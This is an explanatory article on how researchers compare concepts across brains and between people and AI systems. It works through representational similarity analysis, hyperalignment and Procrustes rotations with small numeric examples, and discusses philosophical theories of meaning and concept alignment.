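# Mapping concepts between brains, and between people and AI systems

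## What does it mean for two minds to represent the same concept?

Researchers in neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning all compare concepts between minds. Two people who understand the same thing encode it in different patterns of brain activity, so researchers need a way to tell when different patterns represent the same concept. For brain data, they mostly use representational similarity analysis, hyperalignment and the shared response model. They also apply these methods and similar ones to artificial neural networks, partly to find out whether an AI system that uses a word such as "dog" or "fair" has anything like a person's concept.

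John Locke already wondered whether anyone could discover that two people see colours differently (cited in Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues' 2023 survey of the field, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*). Researchers can now write down both sides of the comparison as numbers. In this literature, a representation is a list of numbers that gives the activity of each unit in a brain or AI system in response to one item.

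### How brain activity becomes a table

Much of the human data comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen levels. Oxygenated blood flow increases around active neurons, so the signal follows their activity indirectly and a few seconds late. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically a few millimetres across, and takes a reading from each every second or so. Each reading reflects the combined activity of the great many neurons in that voxel.

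*Decoding the Brain*, a paper on the limits of this kind of data, introduces the method with an imaginary experiment. People look at stripes in two orientations over many trials while a scanner records their brain activity. The researcher picks a region of visual cortex and asks whether the pattern across its voxels differs between the two orientations. Stacking such patterns produces a response matrix, with one row for each item or moment and one column for each voxel. In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) build this kind of matrix from responses to a whole film. Each of its more than 1,300 rows contains the activity of a patch of cortex at one moment, and each column contains the activity of a single voxel over the film.

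The same kind of table is easier to get from an artificial neural network. The network passes each input through a series of layers, and each unit in a layer takes on a value, called its activation. Recording one layer's activations for 600 sentences gives a response matrix with 600 rows and one column per unit. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) gives the example that the pattern of activations for "bicycle" should be more like the pattern for "unicycle" than the one for "giraffe".

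### Why the columns do not line up

Comparing two people's tables column by column assumes that voxel 1 does the same job in both brains. The usual basis for this assumption is anatomy. Software warps each brain image to fit a standard template, so that the same coordinates point to the same landmark in everybody. This works for large features but fails for fine-grained patterns, where neighbouring voxels differ from each other, because two brains can hold the same information in different local arrangements.

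Haxby and colleagues report how much is missed when brains are matched by anatomy alone. A program receives one person's brain activity during a short stretch of a film and has to pick out the same stretch from other people's data. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The program succeeds 1.0% of the time on average with anatomical matching, and 13.7% of the time after hyperalignment, which re-mixes each person's voxels before the comparison. Anatomical matching therefore captures some of what people's brains have in common during a film, but much of it only shows up once the researcher stops matching voxel to voxel.

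Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Take a patch of cortex with just two voxels, in two people, Ann and Ben.

| Item | Ann, voxel 1 | Ann, voxel 2 | Ben, voxel 1 | Ben, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| wolf | 15 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| teapot | 10 | 10 | 14 | 2 |

Ann's second voxel responds only to the teapot. Ben has no voxel like that, and his second voxel responds least to the teapot. But if we plot each item as a point, with voxel 1 on the horizontal axis and voxel 2 on the vertical, the three points form the same triangle for both people, except that Ben's is flipped over. In both brains, the distance from dog to wolf is 5, from dog to teapot is 10, and from wolf to teapot is about 11.2.

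An AI system has no anatomy to match. Unit 40 in one network shares only its number with unit 40 in another, because training starts from random values and any unit could have ended up with any function. The two networks may also have different numbers of units.

Some unit in the second network could still do the job of unit 40 under a different number. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that this happens more often than chance would predict across networks of different designs. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They used part of a set of 627 sentences to pair each unit in one model with its best match in another, then checked the pairs on the rest. The correlation averaged 0.27. When they rotated one model's table at random, which mixes the columns but preserves the distances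 between rows, the average fell to 0.25. The correlation fell for every pair of models, so single units do carry some meaning of their own, but the mixed columns matched nearly as well as the original ones. Between models and human fMRI data, the correlations started below 0.1 and fell by a larger proportion, 17% in one experiment and 27% in another.

### Geometry

The scrambling does not change the distances at all. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, base their account of the brain's codes on this fact. Each item is a point in a space with one axis per voxel, neuron or artificial unit, and the representational geometry is the set of all distances between the points. To compare raw patterns from two brains, a researcher must first work out which voxels in one correspond to which voxels in the other, and that generally requires a separate set of data. Distances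 can be compared without this step because both brains have a distance from "dog" to "wolf", however their voxels correspond. The same is true of a monkey's neurons or the units of a network. Representational similarity analysis starts from a table of these distances, called the dissimilarity matrix.

Comparing geometry also reveals more than checking whether the same information is present. Kriegeskorte and Kievit review an fMRI study by Brouwer and Heeger in which activity in V1, an early visual area, was enough to tell which colour a person was looking at. The arrangement of the colours in V1 did not match how similar they look to people, but the arrangement in V4, a later area, did. Two systems can therefore both distinguish red from orange while only one represents them as similar. This matters when either system generalises, because items that lie close together are easy to treat alike.

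### Relations, reference and use

Whether a match in geometry is a match in concepts depends on what gives a concept its content, and on that philosophers disagree.

According to conceptual role theory, a concept's content is its role in thinking, which consists of its connections to other concepts and the inferences it supports. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues for this using the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see, larger than a house, or a radio tag inside the envelope. Nobody who knows the word has considered all of these possibilities, so acquaintance with the actual objects cannot fix its meaning. Very roughly, these stamps share the same role, which is that you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as payment,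 the concept of a stamp changed too, and nobody had to relearn the word.

Piantadosi and Hill themselves link conceptual role to geometry. They argue that if meaning lies in how internal states relate to each other, then we have to look for it in those relations, in a brain or in a language model, and cannot determine it from the training data and architecture. They cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the layout of colour space. But distances capture only a small part of conceptual role. A distance is the same in both directions and does not distinguish between kinds of relation. You cannot work out from the distance between "stamp" and "letter" which one goes on the other, or from the distance between "vixen" and "fox" that every vixen is a fox but not every fox is a vixen.

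The theory also has a long-standing problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes. No two people share all their beliefs, so no two people draw all the same conclusions from a word, and by the theory's standard they never mean exactly the same thing by it. Some defenders answer that similar meanings are good enough. Critics reply that counting the inferences two people share already requires knowing which of their concepts are the same. Experiments avoid this problem, but only by relying partly on the outside world. Both people look at the same photograph of a dog, so the experimenter knows which rows correspond without first settling what either person means.

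Externalists think the content of a thought depends partly on the outside world. Their best-known argument is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* retells. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. In 1750 nobody could tell the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that even then, a person on Earth who said "water" referred to H2O, while that person's exact double on Twin Earth referred to XYZ. Tyler Burge made a similar argument about communities. In his example, Jane believes she has arthritis in her thigh, which is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the same Jane, with the same internal history, lived in a community that used the word for a wider class of ailments, her belief would be about a different disease and would be true.

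If the externalists are right, matching geometry is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a concept. The doubles on Earth and Twin Earth would produce identical response matrices but have different concepts. Jane and her doctor would share a concept even though each connects it to different beliefs. Many philosophers resist this view. Some say Jane never had the doctor's concept, and others split content into a narrow part inside the head and a wide part that depends on the surroundings. In a 2009 poll that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted externalism or leaned toward it.

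Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and broader versions of conceptual role theory count what a person perceives before applying a word, and what they do afterwards, as part of that use. On this broader view, two systems could agree on every question about which things are alike and still have different concepts of a pedestrian if only one of them brakes for pedestrians.

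For language models, the debate is whether text alone can connect a word to a thing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) assumes that the meaning of a public word fundamentally involves a relation to whatever the word stands for. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) draw on the externalist tradition to take the other side. They argue that the text a model learns from has a history of human use, which may be enough for the model's words to refer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) calls this account incomplete because it connects a model's words to earlier human uses without fully explaining what reference is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Pavlick with another reply, that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations and not by thought experiment alone. That seems reasonable for the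 relational part of content, but a table of distances alone cannot show whether a network's "water" refers to H2O.

### Three goals under one word

Researchers call nearly all of this "alignment", and the word covers at least three different jobs, which Muttenthaler and colleagues separate.

Researchers match two systems for three purposes. The first is to measure how similar the systems are, as neuroscientists have done with humans and monkeys who looked at the same pictures of objects. This produces a score and changes neither system. The second is to bring the systems into a shared space, so that a researcher can translate a pattern from one to the other. Hyperalignment and the shared response model do this for brains. The third is to make one system more like the other. Engineers do this when they train a small network to imitate a large one, or adjust a vision network until its choices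 of the odd one out among images agree better with people's.

These are easy to confuse. A good translation between a person's brain data and a network doesn't change the network, just as a French–English dictionary doesn't make French more like English. Nor does a high similarity score provide a translation. The line between translating and changing can also be unclear. Researchers sometimes leave a vision network unchanged and fit a linear map on top of it that brings it closer to human similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues count this as increasing alignment, but it could just as fairly be called a translation, at least until the system starts to use the remapped version.

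### Concepts before values

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, or getting AI systems to act on goals and principles that people hold. Concept alignment is the degree to which an AI system and people divide up and relate things in the same way. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that it has to come before value alignment.

Rane and colleagues reason that people value things as they conceive of them. A young child who sees juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one will believe that the tall glass holds more. Even if the child and an adult both want to share the juice fairly, they will disagree about what a fair share is, because only the adult has the concept of volume. Rane and colleagues find the same gap in machines that use our labels. One image classifier had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf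 photographs. A self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. They attribute this to the system having no concept of crossing there, so telling it to value pedestrians' lives would not have helped much.

The problem gets worse when a machine has to work out people's values by watching them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a person who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who takes for granted that the person knows about bike lanes could conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. In symbols, the standard learner looks for the reward R that best explains the behaviour ζ, which means computing P(R | ζ), and it assumes that the person plans with the true rules of the situation, T. The 2023 paper proposes computing P(R, T̃ | ζ) instead, where T̃ is the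 person's own simplified picture of the rules. The paper also gives a limit on how far apart the two learners can end up on the true task:

difference in performance ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest gap between T and T̃)

R_max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. When γ is 0.9, the gap between T and T̃ is multiplied by 90 R_max. When γ is 0.99, it is multiplied by 9,900 R_max. These figures are for the worst case, and how bad the usual case is remains open, although the paper's simulations did produce learners that were confidently wrong about what a person wanted.

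The argument shows that a learner who ignores concepts can get values badly wrong, but "prerequisite" may be too strong a word. In the paper's own solution, the learner infers concepts and values together from the same behaviour, so neither has to be finished before the other begins. The concepts also don't have to match perfectly. Rane and colleagues point out that one person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, and they can still talk about apples without trouble.

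A mismatch between concepts can matter even in ordinary requests. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI agent to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The agent adds bright colours and cartoons, but the requester wanted less text and bold, simple shapes. Both have the goal of a poster that a child will like, so their values don't conflict. They differ on which features make a poster "visually appealing", what those features should look like and which matter most. The requester sees only the poster, not how the agent interpreted the phrase, and so has to guess at a correction. "Make it less childish" might tone down the colours and leave all the text in place.

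The agent's reading was not strange, either, since most people may well mean bright colours and cartoons by that phrase. An AI system can come close to the average person's concept and still misunderstand the person who gave the instruction.

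## How does representational similarity analysis compare two minds?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores how alike two systems are by correlating their dissimilarity matrices, so researchers don't have to match up voxels or units first. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the underlying idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared people's similarity judgments for a set of objects with how closely the objects' features matched.

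### Four items, two people

The first step is to choose the items, and the result will only cover distinctions among them. A set of four animals can't show whether two people separate animals from vehicles. This example therefore uses a dog, a cat, a car and a van, with two voxels recorded in each of two people. The numbers below are invented, and a negative value means the voxel was less active than its average.

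| Item | Person A, voxel 1 | Person A, voxel 2 | Person B, voxel 1 | Person B, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| car | −3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| van | −3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Person A's voxel 1 is high for animals and low for vehicles, while Person B's voxel 1 is high for the cat and the van and low for the dog and the car. The correlation between those two columns is zero, and so is the correlation between the two columns for voxel 2.

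The next step is to choose a distance between patterns. The simplest is Euclidean distance, which is what a ruler would measure if you plotted the items on paper. For Person A's dog and cat it is √((3 − 3)² + (1 − (−1))²) = 2. Working out all six pairs fills the dissimilarity matrix:

| | dog | cat | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6.3 |
| cat | 2 | 0 | 6.3 | 6 |
| car | 6 | 6.3 | 0 | 2 |
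| van | 6.3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Person B's patterns give exactly the same table.

To turn two matrices into a score, the researcher lists the distances from each in the same order and correlates the two lists. Each list needs only the six distances above the diagonal, because the diagonal is always zero and the lower half repeats the upper half. Both people's lists are 2, 6, 6.3, 6.3, 6, 2, so their correlation is 1. A network might instead place dog at (3, 1), car at (3, −1), cat at (−3, 1) and van at (−3, −1), which puts dog next to car. Its list would be 6, 2, 6.3, 6.3, 2, 6, and its correlation with either person would be −0.38.

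Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend this because fMRI may distort the sizes of the distances between neural patterns. The choice of rank correlation also matters, because some models predict only that items in the same category are close together and items in different categories are far apart, so many of their predicted distances are tied. Nili and colleagues simulated data whose true geometry they knew. Spearman's correlation, a common choice, ranked two of these crude models above the true one, but Kendall's tau-a ranked the true one first.

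### Could the match be luck?

With only four items, a correlation of 1 could easily be luck. An ordinary significance test won't work here because it assumes independent data points, and moving the dog changes three of the six distances at once. The usual test shuffles the item labels on one matrix many times and recalculates the correlation each time, to see how often random labels give a match this good. Of the 24 ways to order four items, four give a correlation of 1, so a perfect score would turn up by chance one time in six. (Swapping dog with cat and car with van, for example, leaves every distance unchanged.) Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, and their software requires 20.

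Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed the same 92 pictures of objects, animals, faces and body parts to two monkeys and four people. They used electrodes to record 674 single neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and fMRI to record 316 voxels in the corresponding human region. They liken the fine-grained pattern in such a region to a fingerprint, because everyone has the region but the pattern is unique to each individual.

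For each species, they took every pair of images and computed 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. This gave 4,186 distances per species, and the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.49. Fewer than one in 10,000 random relabellings gave a correlation that high. In both species the images fell into animate and inanimate groups, with faces and bodies forming smaller groups among the animate ones, although the analysis did not use category labels.

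The animate–inanimate split might have produced the whole correlation, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also measured it within categories. It was 0.51 among the animate images and 0.20 among the inanimate ones, which means the two species share some finer similarities too. The researchers found no match among the human faces (−0.05), but a real match could be hard to see in the 66 pairs that 12 images give. The species differed most in where they placed an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two images that the human participants described as ambiguous.

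### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.49 is hard to judge without knowing how high it could have gone. Even a perfect model of human IT cortex would score below 1, because each person's matrix contains noise and people differ. The perfect model's score is called the noise ceiling, and Nili and colleagues estimate it from the people's own matrices.

For the upper limit, researchers average everyone's matrices, correlate each person's matrix with that average, and take the mean of the correlations. No other single matrix can fit the group better than the average. This estimate is slightly too high because the average includes each person's own noise. For the lower limit, they compare each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's.

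If the limits are 0.60 and 0.50, a model that scores 0.45 has reached between 75% and 90% of the best possible score. A model that scores 0.55 falls between the limits, so there is no point in looking for a better one until someone collects better data.

The ceiling drops when the scanner is noisy, and it also drops when people have different geometries, because no single matrix can then fit them all. These two causes matter differently to the user of an AI system. A model at the ceiling fits the group as well as one matrix can, but it may still fit a given member poorly.

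### Which distance, and what noise does to it

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation across voxels or neurons. It ignores the overall strength of the response. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are 3.7 apart by Euclidean distance, but their correlation distance is 0 because the second is double the first. Kriegeskorte and Kievit consider this useful because it separates the analysis from the question of how active a region is. But correlation distance can mislead when responses are weak. If two items barely affect a region, their patterns are mostly noise and have a correlation near 0. Their distance is therefore about 1, as if the region distinguished them clearly.

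Correlation distance also depends on how the information is spread over the voxels, which defeats some of the point of RSA. Rotating Person A's four points by 45 degrees leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, but by correlation distance the dog goes from being identical to the cat to being identical to the car. This is an extreme case, because a correlation across two voxels can only be 1 or −1. With hundreds of voxels, the effect should normally be much weaker.

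Euclidean distance has its own problem, which is that noise tends to push patterns apart. If every voxel has independent noise with variance σ², then on average

measured squared distance = true squared distance + 2 × (number of voxels) × σ²

With σ² = 1, the squared distance between Person A's dog and cat rises from 4 to 8, and between dog and car from 36 to 40. Every pair's squared distance rises by the same amount here, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if some items are noisier than others, or if two items share noise, for instance because they appeared close together in time.

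Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher measures every item in at least two separate runs and finds the difference between two items' patterns in each run. Multiplying the two differences voxel by voxel and adding the products gives the cross-validated squared distance. Suppose the true difference between Person A's dog and cat patterns (dog minus cat) is (0, 2), but it is measured as (1, 2.5) in the first run and (−1, 2) in the second. The ordinary squared distances are 7.25 and 5, both above the true value of 4. The cross-validated one is 1 × (−1) + 2.5 × 2 = 4. It usually won't be exact, but errors in separate runs are independent, so they cancel on average. If two items have the same true pattern, the estimates scatter around zero and some are negative.

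*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared several distances on simulations and four fMRI datasets. The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales the data so that noise is equal in every direction, performed better than correlation distance. The measured distances also depend on how each item's pattern is estimated from the fMRI data. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the standard method, linear regression, adds false structure to the similarity matrix.

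### New people and new items

Researchers usually want a conclusion about people and pictures in general, not just the ones in the experiment. The relabelling test covers only the people who took part. Comparing two models' scores across participants, for example with a t-test, extends the result to new people but not to new pictures.

In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs of models that performed equally well over a pool of 1,000 items, then simulated experiments that used a smaller sample of those items. By chance, one model fits any given sample better than the other. Tests that accounted only for differences between people produced a false winner up to 60% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. The error rate rose with the number of participants, reaching 60% with 40 of them, because a larger group only gives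 a more precise measurement on the same unrepresentative items.

Their remedy is a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing people and items at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed. Drawing both at once overstates the uncertainty. Write P for the variance that comes from the choice of people, I for the choice of items and N for noise. Real repetitions of the experiment would vary by P + I + N. Redrawing only people gives about P + N, redrawing only items gives I + N, and redrawing both gives P + I + 3N, because the noise gets in three times. Schütt and colleagues combine the three results so that the excess cancels:

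2 × [(P + N) + (I + N)] − (P + I + 3N) = P + I + N

In their simulations, this was accurate with at least about 20 people and 40 items. By that standard, the 2008 study used plenty of pictures but too few people and monkeys to draw conclusions about either species as a whole.

### Similarity ratings and odd-one-out choices

Representational similarity analysis doesn't require brain data. If people rate how similar two items are, their answers can go directly into a dissimilarity matrix, without a response matrix. Nili and colleagues mention other sources, such as how often people confuse two items and how quickly they tell them apart.

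Rating every pair takes too long when there are many items. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are the most alike. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) uses the THINGS dataset, which has about 4.7 million of these choices from some 12,000 people. The dataset covers 1,854 objects, which can form about a billion trios, so people have judged less than half a percent of them. To fill the gaps, the dataset's makers fitted a model that gives each object a list of 66 numbers. The distances between these lists make up the human matrix.

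Mehta and Bonner compared this matrix with the layers of many vision networks. They chose each network's best layer using one set of objects and scored it on another, since using the same objects for both would inflate the score. Networks trained to sort photographs into a few broad classes matched people's judgments more closely than any other network they tested, including large models with far more training data. A network trained on just eight classes did better than the same kind of network trained on 1,000.

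A matrix from behaviour is related to one from the brain but can't replace it. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge objects as similar when they produce similar patterns in IT cortex. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that people's judgments also emphasise the divisions between human and non-human and between natural and man-made, which IT cortex does not emphasise in the same way. Brain recordings can also show where and when a match occurs. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the match with similarity judgments was strongest in the ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas of the brain. Recordings of the magnetic fields around the head showed that the match began 80 to 100 milliseconds after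 an image appeared.

Ratings are especially useful for studying AI systems because they work even when a company keeps its model's activations private. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked language models to rate from 0 to 100 how related two words were, for every pair from a list of 67. Eight people had already rated the same 2,211 pairs. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to the group average, though no model's ratings were more than moderately close to any one person's. The scores also shifted with the wording of the prompt and the model's settings, so a matrix built from them describes a model under particular instructions. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the same similarities when it writes code or plans a trip.

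### No translation

A single correlation over all pairs can hide individual items that are badly out of place, and two systems can agree for superficial reasons. RSA also uses each system's units without reweighting them. If a network has the right features in the wrong proportions, its distances will be off and RSA will give a low score, even though a method that reweights the features might find a good match. For this reason, Mehta and Bonner checked their brain results with a reweighting method and found similar trends.

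RSA also provides no way to translate one system's patterns into the other's. If Person A responds to a horse with (3, 0), a researcher can't use the score of 1 to work out Person B's pattern for a horse. Matching matrices guarantee that some rule maps A's points onto B's and preserves all the distances. They don't identify the rule, because rotating or flipping B's points would leave B's matrix unchanged. To find it, a researcher has to go back to the response matrices and work out how to align the two sets of points. In this case the rule is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x). Person B's horse should then be at (0, 3), halfway between the dog and the cat, as it was for Person A.

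## How does hyperalignment map many brains into one space?

With four items and two voxels, the quarter turn that takes Person A's patterns to Person B's is easy to spot. Real brain regions have hundreds of voxels, the measurements contain noise, and most studies have more than two people. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced hyperalignment, which finds the rotations from the data and uses them to bring everyone's responses into one shared space.

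Everyone first watches the same film or looks at the same pictures, so that each row of one person's response matrix corresponds to the same row of everybody else's. Write Bᵢ for person i's response matrix and Rᵢ for that person's rotation. The product BᵢRᵢ has the same rows as Bᵢ, but each column is now a weighted sum of the person's voxels, with the weights in Rᵢ. These new columns are the dimensions of the shared space. The method looks for the rotations that bring everyone's table as close as possible to the group average, M:

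minimise Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖², where M = (1/N) × Σᵢ BᵢRᵢ

N is the number of people, and ‖ ‖² means squaring every entry of a table and adding up the results.

The maps need some restriction, because if any linear map were allowed, we could multiply everyone's table by zero and get perfect agreement. Allowing only rotations (with or without reflection) prevents this, since they keep all the distances between one person's patterns.

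Researchers can also translate one person's brain activity directly into another's, which *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* calls pairwise alignment. But 21 people form 210 pairs, while a shared space needs only 21 maps, one per person.

### The best rotation for two people

With two people, one person's response matrix can serve as the target. If A and B are the matrices from the four-item example, we want the rotation R that brings BR closest to A. The first step is to compute B′A, where ′ means the transpose (rows and columns swapped). To get each entry of B′A, we take one voxel from each person, multiply their responses to each item, and add up the products. For Person B's voxel 2 and Person A's voxel 1, the entry is 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 + (−3) × (−3) + (−3) × (−3) = 36.

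| | Person A, voxel 1 | Person A, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person B, voxel 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Person B, voxel 2 | 36 | 0 |

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which splits any table into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Here B′A = USV′, where S holds the stretches. The best R is UV′, which keeps the two rotations and leaves out the stretch. In this example the stretches are 36 and 4, and setting both to 1 gives an R with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

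This R matches Person B's voxel 2 to Person A's voxel 1, and Person B's voxel 1, with its sign reversed, to Person A's voxel 2. It moves Person B's dog from (−1, 3) to (3, 1), the same point as Person A's dog. The other three items also land on the same points as Person A's.

To see why the formula works, expand the total squared distance:

‖BR − A‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 × tr(R′B′A)

Here tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, so the best R makes tr(R′B′A) largest. Replacing B′A with USV′ and reordering turns that trace into tr(SV′R′U). V′R′U is a product of rotations, so it is also a rotation, and none of its entries can be above 1. The stretches in S are never negative, so the trace is largest when every diagonal entry of V′R′U equals 1, which happens when R = UV′.

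In the example, ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are both 40 and the largest possible trace is 36 + 4 = 40, so the best rotation reduces the total squared distance from 80 to 0. For the network that put the dog next to the car, the total also starts at 80, but the best rotation only reduces it to 32. Rotation doesn't change the distances between a network's points, so it can't move the dog away from the car.

### From two people to a group

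For a group, the rotations depend on the average and the average depends on the rotations, so no formula gives them all at once. Haxby and colleagues work towards the answer in three passes:

1. They pick one person as the reference, rotate a second person's table onto it and average the two. They rotate a third person's table onto that average, average again, and continue until everyone is in.
2. They go back to the original tables, rotate each one onto the average from the first pass, and average the results to get M.
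3. They rotate each original table onto M and keep these rotations as the final Rᵢ.

The first pass alone would give an average that weights people unequally. With four people, the last to enter would count for half, the third for a quarter and the first two for an eighth each. The second pass weights everyone equally. A later version, described in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby, 2018), also leaves each person's own data out of their target average in this pass.

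The procedure is a variant of generalised Procrustes analysis, an older statistical method, and neither has a unique solution. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, point out that the result of hyperalignment depends on the order in which people's data are added. Generalised Procrustes analysis has infinitely many solutions, because rotating the whole shared space doesn't change how closely people's data match. A single dimension of the shared space therefore means less than the distances between patterns.

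### Reading one brain with other people's data

In the 2011 study, 21 people were scanned while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, an action film of just under two hours. Haxby and colleagues studied ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise what they see. They selected 500 voxels in each hemisphere and recorded 2,205 time points. In separate sessions, 10 participants looked at still pictures of faces, houses, chairs and shoes, and the other 11 looked at pictures of six animal species.

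The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell from brain activity what a person is looking at. Normally each person needs their own classifier. Here, the researchers used the rotations from the film to bring everyone's responses to the pictures into the shared space. They then trained the classifier on some people's responses and tested it on someone else's.

| What the program had to identify | Chance | Trained on others, matched by anatomy | Trained on others, hyperaligned | Trained on the same person |
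|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of seven face and object categories | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| An 18-second segment of the film | below 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |

(A program could not learn the film segments from the same person because each person saw each scene only once.)

After hyperalignment, a program that had learned only from other people did as well as one that had learned from the person in question. It also made similar mistakes, such as failing to tell men's faces from women's. But the comparison favours the group, because for the faces and objects the program had 441 patterns to learn from when it used nine other people and only 49 when it used one person. The equal scores show that a lot of other people's data can make up for having little of your own. People may still differ in ways this comparison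 missed, and Haxby and colleagues say that more data from each person should reveal some of these differences.

The shared space started with 1,000 dimensions, one for each voxel. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the group's average responses varied most, and kept the top 35. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 64.8% for faces and objects, 67.6% for animals and 68.3% for film segments, but it was lower with only 20 dimensions. The number 35 is specific to these tests, one brain region and the resolution of fMRI, so we shouldn't read it as the number of features people use to recognise things.

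### Why researchers fit the rotations to films

A rotation has to work for patterns that weren't used to fit it, and a few items aren't enough to determine it. Suppose we only had the dog from the four-item example. The quarter turn takes Person B's dog to Person A's dog, but so does a certain reflection. The quarter turn puts Person B's cat at (3, −1), where it belongs, while the reflection puts it at (1.8, 2.6). With two voxels, one more item is enough to rule out the reflection. A rotation of 500 voxels has 124,750 free parameters, and fixing them all takes about 500 sufficiently different patterns.

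Haxby and colleagues tested this by fitting the rotations to the still pictures instead. Rotations from the faces and objects worked well for faces and objects (62.9%) but reached only 17.6% on film segments, while rotations from the film reached 65.8% for the same people. Rotations from the animal pictures reached 28.3% on film segments, compared with 74.9% for rotations from the film. On the animal pictures, they did better than rotations from the film (76.2% against 68.0%). A narrow set of items therefore works for a narrow question, and may even be better than a broad set.

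When the researchers removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, accuracy on the pictures stayed the same, so the film didn't work just because it contained the same things as the pictures. The best results took about 85 minutes of film. In their 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues suggest that films work well because they engage vision, hearing, language, memory and social understanding together, and because a story lets people anticipate what comes next. Experiments with pictures usually randomise the order, so people can't predict the next picture.

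Researchers still use the same film. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* takes its rotations from the second half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and applies them to a separate experiment.

A rotation needs to be tested on new data, because fitting it nearly always makes the tables it was fitted to look more alike. Fitting reduced the mismatch between Person A and the network from 80 to 32, even though the two group the items differently. With hundreds of voxels, a rotation can also line up patterns of pure noise. Haxby and colleagues therefore fitted the rotations on one half of the film and tested them on the other.

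### Carrying the group's pattern back into one brain

Hyperalignment also works in the opposite direction. The transpose of a rotation undoes it, so multiplying by Rᵢ′ takes a pattern from the shared space back to person i's own voxels:

predicted patterns for person i = MRᵢ′

In the four-item example, Person A's space is the shared space, and R′ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying Person A's horse position, (3, 0), by R′ gives (0, 3), the position that the quarter turn gave for Person B's horse.

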